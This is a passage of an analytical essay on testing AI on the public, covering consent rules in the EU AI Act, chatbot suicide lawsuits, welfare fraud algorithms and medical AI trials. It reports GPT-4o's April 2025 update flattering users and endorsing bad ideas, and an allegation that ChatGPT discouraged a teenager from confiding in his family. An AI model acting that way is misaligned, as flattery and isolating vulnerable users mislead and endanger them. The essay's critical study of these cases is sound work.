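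Article 61 requires freely given, documented consent before a person takes part. The developer must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and can have their data deleted. On paper, these articles cover all four parts of valid consent reasonably well, but a job applicant may still doubt that refusing is harmless when the employer asks for consent.

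A decision is also easier to reverse than its effects. If a test system wrongly rejects someone for a flat, the landlord can cancel the rejection a week later, but by then another tenant may have moved in. The safest way to test is in shadow mode, where the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output.

As an exception, police may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved and that their data are deleted afterwards. Read literally, this allows only something close to shadow mode. If officers stop the people a face-scanning trial flags, they will sooner or later stop an innocent person, as the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, and that is a negative effect. But the police will usually be the first to judge whether a test had negative effects, and people who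 do not know about a test cannot complain about it.

The European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but did not propose weakening the consent requirements in Article 61. Its proposal became the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026 and also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 61 protects people only during tests before a system is sold. Until the main duties apply, a developer that wants to learn from real use can sell the system instead, and the Act does not require the developer to get consent from the people the system is used on.

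A less severe form of the same gap will remain afterwards. A company needs a person's consent to try out a hiring system on her for six months, but not to use the finished product on her, even if the company keeps learning from that use and changing the product. These articles mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Consent seems easy to establish for chatbots, since people choose to use them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

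In two public explanations, OpenAI said that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. The new version did well in standard tests, and the small number of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. It later called the decision to launch wrong.

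The episode supports iterative deployment in one respect, because real use revealed the fault and the company removed it within days. But users in an earlier small trial had approved of the flattering version, since people tend to approve of flattery. John Wentworth's worry that ratings reward faults raters overlook describes this case well. The trial users also did not know which version they had, so their approval was not consent to being flattered.

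Earlier testing could have caught the fault. By 2022, researchers had published ways to measure sycophancy. One method is to ask a model the same question for users with opposite opinions and count how often its answer changes to match theirs. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such problems as reasons to block a launch and will sometimes invite users to opt in to an early test.

### The Raine lawsuit

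Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. Rolling back the update therefore restored a model much like the one he had used.

Adam's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Orlins's summary in *Objection*, a newsletter that takes the family's side, their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see how he felt, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's further claim that OpenAI used blocking technology to stop requests for copyrighted material but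 chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the figures are right, OpenAI's systems detected the danger months before anyone acted on it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says Adam had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, that people around him had ignored his appeals for help, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times. It also argues that he broke the terms of service, which forbid asking about self-harm and require minors to have a parent's permission (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer replied Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The full chat logs are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either account.

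The company's terms are poor evidence of consent, whether or not they hold up in court. Age and despair both limit a 16-year-old's capacity to consent, and requiring a parent's permission does not help if the company never asked a parent. The terms may allocate blame after a death even though nobody in the family agreed to the risk.

No trial had settled these questions by the autumn of 2026. In February a judge combined Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the Raine family's objection, and paused them all until the courts assigned a trial judge (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight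 state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October.

### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

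These numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. For some, a patient reply late at night may have helped. To find out whether ChatGPT does more harm than good, researchers would have to compare similar people who use it differently.

Based on these figures, a pilot with 10,000 ordinary users would include about 15 people a week with signs of suicidal planning. A developer that looked for such conversations would therefore have found them almost at once, even in a pilot that small.

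### Safeguards added afterwards

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress and human reviewers agree. It stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, and in 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. More than 170 clinicians helped it improve the model's replies. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026 (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

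The 91% score is a real improvement on hard cases, but OpenAI ran the test itself and measured replies rather than what happened to people. Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts when few users are in danger. Suppose it catches 90% of users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, of whom 1,500 are in danger, it will raise 1,350 correct alerts and nearly 10,000 false ones, so only about one in eight will be right. This is a good reason to have people review the alerts, and it helps explain why a company might hesitate to wake a parent, but it doesn't justify letting a conversation continue unchanged.

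Another family says that the changes failed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age, that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody told them. No court has tested these claims yet. Parental alerts work only if a parent has linked the accounts, so they tend to protect children whose parents already suspect there is something to watch for.

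### What earlier testing could have shown

OpenAI could have learned some of what it learned from the public through testing instead. Clinicians can play a distressed teenager over hundreds of messages while testers check whether the safeguards weaken as the conversation grows. OpenAI now tests long conversations, and it could have used this method before a death occurred. Van de Poel's first condition, that there is no other reasonable way to learn, was therefore not met for these faults.

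Other effects take time and real users to detect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 consenting adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study shows that developers can learn about slow psychological harm from people who have agreed to take part.

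The study of 981 people also shows the limits of testing only with consent. At the rate OpenAI later reported, one or two participants would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and none were children. Researchers cannot ethically recruit suicidal teenagers to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse. A developer that tests only on people who can validly consent therefore learns least about those who cannot, while releasing to everyone provides that information by exposing them to possible harm.

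Under research ethics, adults usually take part in a study before children do, and children join with a parent's permission and, if they are old enough, their own agreement. A chatbot developer could likewise give a new model to adults first, study the long conversations, have outside clinicians test it, and only then open it to teenagers whose parents have agreed. Mathias Habib's parents ask for a similar restriction on children's access until someone independent verifies that ChatGPT is safe. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats after families sued it.

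Keeping teenagers out would deprive some of a source of help and lead others to lie about their age or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Reliable age checks also require adults to give up some privacy. A developer can reduce these problems by offering teenagers a restricted version that helps with schoolwork and connects them to a person when they are in distress. Such a version fits van de Poel's condition of extra protection better than a ban or full access.

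## Contesting a decision and leaving the system

The sixth premise of iterative deployment is that people can contest a system's results and can leave the system. Parents who distrust a chatbot can delete it from their child's phone, but a woman on unemployment benefit cannot opt out of the software that checks her claim. If it wrongly flags her claim as fraudulent, she has to get that finding withdrawn or pay. When people can neither contest a result nor leave, a fault keeps harming them, and those who could correct it hear very little about it.

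### Explanation, appeal, human review and refusal

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. An explanation gives a claimant the agency's reasons for its decision. An appeal lets her take the decision to someone with the authority to overturn it. Human review means both an official and the software examine the case. Refusal means she can have an official decide the case without the software.

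Explanations, appeals, human review and the right to refuse automated processing can all be formally available and still fail to help a claimant. An explanation that cites "income history" doesn't help her if it omits that the agency credited her with her brother's wages. She will miss a 30-day appeal deadline if the notice goes to an online account she no longer opens. An official who has two minutes for each case and sees the software's verdict on the screen will probably approve most verdicts. The right to refuse does little for her if the manual queue takes four months and her rent is due on Friday.

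### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. If a bank's new fraud filter wrongly blocks the cards of 1,000 customers and 300 of those customers switch banks, managers will see the loss in the accounts even if none of the 300 explains why. The other 700 may complain, and the bank has reason to listen because they could leave too.

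A benefit agency gets no such warning. A claimant who gives up after a wrongful refusal has nowhere else to apply, and her departure saves the agency money, so managers may count it as a success. She can complain, but only to the body that controls her income.

Hirschman thought that exit sometimes fails to improve a service. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, which kept performing badly although its customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers most likely to press for improvement had left, and the state covered the railway's losses. A provider therefore learns from exit only if it needs the people who leave. If richer people can pay to avoid a public system, those who remain may be the least able to complain about it.

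### What appeals leave out

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions with a new system and gets 10,000 of them wrong. Of the people it wronged, 3% appeal, and all of them win. The agency sees 300 reversals, an apparent error rate of 0.3%, when the true rate is 10%. The other 9,700 people are left with the wrong decision.

The apparent rate is even more misleading when the agency uses it to judge whether an update has helped. Suppose the next version gets 20,000 decisions wrong, but a more confusing letter cuts the share of wronged people who appeal to 1%. The agency now sees 200 reversals, so its apparent error rate has fallen by a third even though it has wronged twice as many people.

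Appeals can lead developers to fix the wrong faults. If a system wrongs 10,000 people, 1,000 of them may have an adviser. If 21% of that group appeal, compared with 1% of the other 9,000, people with advisers file 210 of the 300 appeals. A developer who relies on appeals to find faults will then mostly fix the ones that affect people with advisers, who are a tenth of the victims.

The agency can correct this cheaply by re-examining a random sample of decisions. A sample of 1,000 would reveal about 100 mistakes and put the true error rate between about 8% and 12%, with 95% confidence. Officials can usually tell from payslips whether a claimant was entitled to her money. Courts can't check decisions to deny bail in this way, because nobody can know how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

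### Three welfare systems compared

Governments in Australia, Michigan and Amsterdam each built a system to find people who were receiving, or about to receive, benefits they were not entitled to.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | Smart Check (Amsterdam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Compared averaged yearly income with benefit claims | Looked for discrepancies and made findings of fraud, often with no official involved | Scored new applications to select some for investigation |
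| Scale | Debts against about 433,000 people | About 40,000 people falsely accused | Nearly 1,600 applications |
| Warnings | Legal advice in 2014, tribunal rulings from 2017 | Complaints from claimants and their lawyers | Claimants' council in 2022, the city's own tests |
| Time from launch to correction | About four years | About two years | Less than a year |
| Redress | Refunds, cancelled debts, two compensation settlements | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | None reported |

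### Robodebt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a yearly total. From 2015 the welfare agency divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 for the year would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The agency would then expect her to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

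The software did this arithmetic correctly, but the rule it applied was wrong. An average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the law did not allow the agency to claim a debt on that basis alone. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

Some people won their appeals. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The agency did not change the scheme or appeal the rulings, though an appeal might have led to a binding judgment. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other claimants could not cite them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cancelled her debt, so the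 court no longer had to decide whether the debt was lawful. That November, another claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a declaration that her debt was unlawful, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone the same month.

By then the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A public inquiry heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

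### MiDAS

Michigan introduced MiDAS, its automated unemployment benefit system, in October 2013. The software checked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' reports and, like Robodebt, could spread a person's earnings over weeks they had not worked. It sent a questionnaire to the people it flagged and treated a missing answer as grounds for a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The state could then demand the money back with interest, add a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the total from wages and tax refunds.

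When the state later reviewed these findings, it concluded that 85% of the about 40,000 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,600 in which an official had taken some part. Officials had therefore helped accuse thousands of innocent people. The difference between the two error rates doesn't measure how much the officials' involvement reduced mistakes, because the second group may have contained different kinds of cases.

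Michigan's problem was partly its policy of treating silence as guilt, which better software would only have carried out more efficiently. The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. The people it had accused had to go to the state's Supreme Court to win the right to claim damages, and a court approved their settlement in early 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

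### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for scoring welfare applications, in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and it resigned over the affair in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to show that it could do better. Smart Check used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model whose scores officials could trace back to individual facts.

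The model could not reject anyone, but even an investigation can do harm. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Social Welfare Funders' Briefing* (2025) describes intrusive home visits to people whom such systems had wrongly flagged as likely fraudsters. Amsterdam's investigators could also demand bank statements, and payments might stop during an investigation.

Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on a year of past applications, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, whose journalists obtained the model and its results, found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight than others, and the gap nearly disappeared.

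In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran a pilot on new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

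The pilot was also small. Suppose it included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The number for women is about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted to keep testing for another year or so.

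Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. This was easier than in Australia or Michigan, partly because the city had decided beforehand that the model had to be fair and better than its staff, and the city measured both itself instead of waiting for appeals. Groot Wassink also expected that other parties would rightly attack him if he defended a biased algorithm. Australia's government, by contrast, had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget.

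The city stopped early, but it estimates that it had already spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, and some applicants had gone through investigations they should not have faced. It also went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, complained that going back was also a decision, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. The city could have kept the model running in shadow mode, which would have given De Koning his extra year of data without putting applicants at risk.

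Claimants had opposed the trial from the start. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the trial, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, so the council had a voice, in Hirschman's terms, in how the algorithm was designed but could not stop the trial.

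Researchers disagree about how much a city can find out before such a trial. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases in its welfare algorithm before using it, by examining the categories it relied on and their history in Dutch welfare. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for such bias, so it missed even faults an ordinary check would have caught. Amsterdam's experience supports Weerts, because its checks were thorough and the live results still reversed their findings.

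The public explanation of Smart Check is also out of date. *Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, correctly lists it as out of use. But the entry still states that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at finding applications to investigate. The pilot contradicted both claims.

### People who cannot leave

Research ethics gives people the right to withdraw from a study without penalty. Mollen (2023), in *Moving out of the Human Vivarium*, asks what this right means in experimental homes, where residents live for years among technologies being tested. Researchers can remove a device from a participant's own home if she changes her mind, but a participant who has moved into the researchers' house has to move out to withdraw. Moving house in the UK cost about £7,000 on average in 2020, and she may not find another home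 at the same rent. Mollen counts this cost as a penalty, even if nobody intended it, because withdrawing leaves her worse off than before she joined, and the prospect of that loss pressures her to stay.

By that test, a benefit claimant can withdraw from a trial only if she still gets a decision on the same terms and about as quickly. In Amsterdam's pilot the model scored every incoming application, so she could avoid it only by not applying. If a claimant refuses the software, an official can check her application instead. She would still face scrutiny, which answers the possible objection that fraudsters would be the first to opt out. These checks take staff time, which the agency should include in the cost of the trial.

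Prisoners have even less choice. If a prison tests software that analyses phone calls, a prisoner can opt out only by not phoning his family. American rules for federally funded research limit the kinds of study that may involve prisoners and require assurance that parole boards will ignore whether someone took part. Those rules don't apply when a prison buys the same software for everyday use, because the prison isn't conducting research.

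Refugees may have to give up personal data to receive food and shelter. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected fingerprints and other data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that the Bangladeshi government had passed data to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. The UN agency said that it had asked refugees for permission to share their data and that they could refuse without losing aid. Nearly all the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that nobody had told them the data would be used for anything except aid. A refugee who later learned that she could have refused would have had no way to retrieve her data from Myanmar.

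In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) includes biometric systems in aid camps and technology at borders among examples of research in real-world conditions. He concludes that such research needs its own ethical rules and independent oversight, because researchers cannot respect consent and the right to withdraw without severely altering the research. Prisons, camps and benefit offices can at least identify everyone they affect, which researchers on a public street cannot do. Where people depend on the organisation running the test, it may be right to alter the test severely, for example by using volunteers who have a real alternative.

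### The American rules

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects and monitor them. They must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and stop using any system that doesn't comply.

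Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the memorandum dropped the earlier version's requirement that agencies let people opt out of AI that affected their rights. Welfare claimants lost less from this change than it seems, because the earlier memorandum already exempted systems used only to detect fraud.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. People must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption spares agencies a full assessment for a modest trial, but it gives the first people exposed to the system the weakest guarantee of an appeal, when the agency knows least about how the system works. Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias during such a pilot.

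Human review can exempt a system from the rules for high-impact AI. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, issued guidance on AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office considers AI used to help evaluate applicants probably not high-impact if an official independently examines the applicant's record. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the system as high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

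The distinction makes sense, but an agency cannot tell from the written procedure which side a system falls on. An official who agrees with the software 999 times out of 1,000 may have excellent software or may have stopped reading the files. The agency could find out by including some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems, and that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had published no update. The Department of Energy had reclassified two systems so that the requirements no longer applied. The Treasury's inspector general later examined five high-impact systems that help the tax authority choose its cases,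 and found no documented impact assessment for two (ExecutiveGov, *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, 2026).

The memorandum would not have prevented the large failures of MiDAS or Robodebt. It binds only federal agencies, and MiDAS is a state system. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did.

### The EU right to explanation

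Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article does not itself entitle anyone to have the decision changed or to refuse the system.

The AI Omnibus delays the main high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to explanation is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear how much use a claimant can make of it before those dates. Organisations also don't yet have to keep the records that the high-risk duties will require, and a good explanation may depend on those records.

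European data protection law already gives people some help in contesting automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final choice. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after a credit check. It said she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

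### Collective challenge and the power to stop a system

Even a well-designed appeals process favours people with time, money and confidence. A claimant who is wrongly charged $400 and thinks she has an even chance of winning can expect to gain $200 by appealing. If the appeal costs her two days' wages, or $240, she is better off paying the charge. An agency that takes small sums from many people can therefore be wrong for years and face few appeals.

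People also cannot detect some faults from their own cases. Among applicants whose claims did not deserve investigation, Amsterdam's first model flagged about 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. A wrongly flagged applicant could have proved that her own application was in order, but she could not have known how often the model wrongly flagged others. Even with the full records, people could dispute what the figures meant. Among all the applicants the model flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the rest had been flagged wrongly, and by this measure the same model looks biased against the Dutch. Settling such a dispute takes data on whole groups and someone able to argue about which measure matters. French campaign groups are attempting this in a case against their national welfare authority, which they accuse of using an algorithm that discriminates against poor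 and disabled people.

Group litigation won money back in Australia and Michigan, but it was slow. It also cannot replace individual appeals, because only the claimant knows about some errors, such as her brother's wages being recorded as hers. Robodebt's managers could ignore Carney's tribunal rulings because each settled only one person's debt. When a tribunal rejects a general rule and not just a finding about one person, the agency should have to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position, including people who did not appeal, or challenge it in a higher court.

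Someone outside the agency also needs the power to suspend a system. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check although his own department had built it, but an official who was counting on its savings might have continued it for another year. An independent body could suspend a system when, for example, more than 5% of a random sample of its decisions were wrong. Berkers's complaint applies here too, because a suspension may return people to officials who make more mistakes or take longer, so the body would have to measure the manual process in the same way.

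A body with the power to suspend a system could suspend only the part that causes harm. In a welfare system this is often debt collection, which an agency can pause while still paying benefits. If such a body had paused Robodebt's collections after Carney's first ruling in March 2017, they would have stopped more than two and a half years earlier, without delaying anyone's benefits.

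## Medicine: trials, monitoring and release in stages

A body that suspends a welfare system needs to know how well officials would do without it. Medical researchers routinely answer that kind of question by giving some patients the new method and others the usual one, then comparing the results.

All six premises of iterative deployment hold in a well-run drug trial. The trial starts with a few people, so common harms show early, and the researchers must report serious ones. An independent committee follows the results and can recommend stopping, which limits the number of people harmed. The company has a reason to correct faults because a regulator can refuse to let it sell the drug. Participants consent, and anyone who thinks the drug is making them ill can say so and go back to ordinary care. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies often introduce AI with far fewer of these protections.

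### The stages of clinical evaluation

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on past records | Whether the output matches known results | Changes in patients or record-keeping, and any effect on staff |
| Shadow mode | Errors on current patients, late or missing data | How staff respond to the output |
| Small supervised study | Confusing alerts, delays, common errors | Rare harms and modest benefits |
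| Randomised or stepped rollout | The average effect on care and on patients | Rare or late harms |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and declining accuracy | Harms that nobody connects with the system |

Take software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its developers can first test it on past records that show who got sepsis. This puts no patient at risk, but the software may rely on clues that would come too late to help a current patient.

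In shadow mode, the software runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Researchers can learn whether blood results arrive early enough and whether the software works on this year's patients, but not whether a nurse who has had twelve false warnings in a shift will read the next one. To learn that, they have to let staff use the software, at first with someone checking every case. Even if none of 300 supervised patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1%, which is the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three.

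In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients, clinicians or hospitals get the software. In a stepped rollout, everyone eventually gets it, but in random order. If four of 20 hospitals join each month, those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Researchers have to allow for the time of year, and no comparison group remains once the last hospital joins. Monitoring after release covers enough patients to reveal a harm that affects one in 100,000, but only if somebody suspects the software. When a patient dies of sepsis, staff may not ask whether the software should have alerted them an hour earlier.

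A comparison group matters because most patients would get better, and some would die, with or without treatment. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often preceded death. Researchers then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The trial showed that a treatment can improve a measurement and still increase deaths. Ordinary practice had not exposed the danger because a doctor who lost a patient would naturally have blamed the heart attack.

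### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, released a sepsis warning model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later reported such a test, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

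Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. According to counts from NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Habib (2021) noted in an editorial that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff therefore had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model looked accurate on past records partly because it drew on what doctors already suspected. Any hospital could have discovered this without a randomised trial by running the model in shadow mode and checking whether its warnings came before the doctor's first antibiotic order.

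Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems while the old version ran silently. They measured how often each version gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where guessing would score 50%. The new version did better at every site, scoring between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one.

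The alerts are still mostly false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which also tested the new version, found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but that there were roughly 24 false individual alerts for every true one.

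The comparison between versions may make the new one look more accurate than it is. Staff saw the new version's alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues used to identify sepsis. They found no change in the overall rate of sepsis, so a large distortion is unlikely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts.

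By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Evidence against the old version had been public for four years, and the new version had been available for three. Publishing the fault was evidently not enough to make every hospital act on it. The 2026 study did not examine deaths, so it cannot show whether the new version saves lives.

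### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician in Nairobi credits an AI tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. The story shows that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or misleads clinicians. Penda Health, the clinic network where she works, has studied both questions with unusual care.

The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must read it but may overrule it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that clinicians had to switch on themselves. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

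Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics could see its signals, while for the other half it ran in shadow mode, with the signals hidden. The study's abstract reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Outside doctors who did not know which clinicians could see the signals reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits.

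In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The drop in treatment errors amounts to one fewer for every 14 visits, which implies that they fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. These rates are high partly because of how the reviewers judged errors. Two reviewers reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error.

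Penda changed the tool during the first month. Clinicians complained that it asked for tests their clinics could not do, so Penda adjusted the tool's instructions. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool slowed down badly when many people used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in testing before release. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

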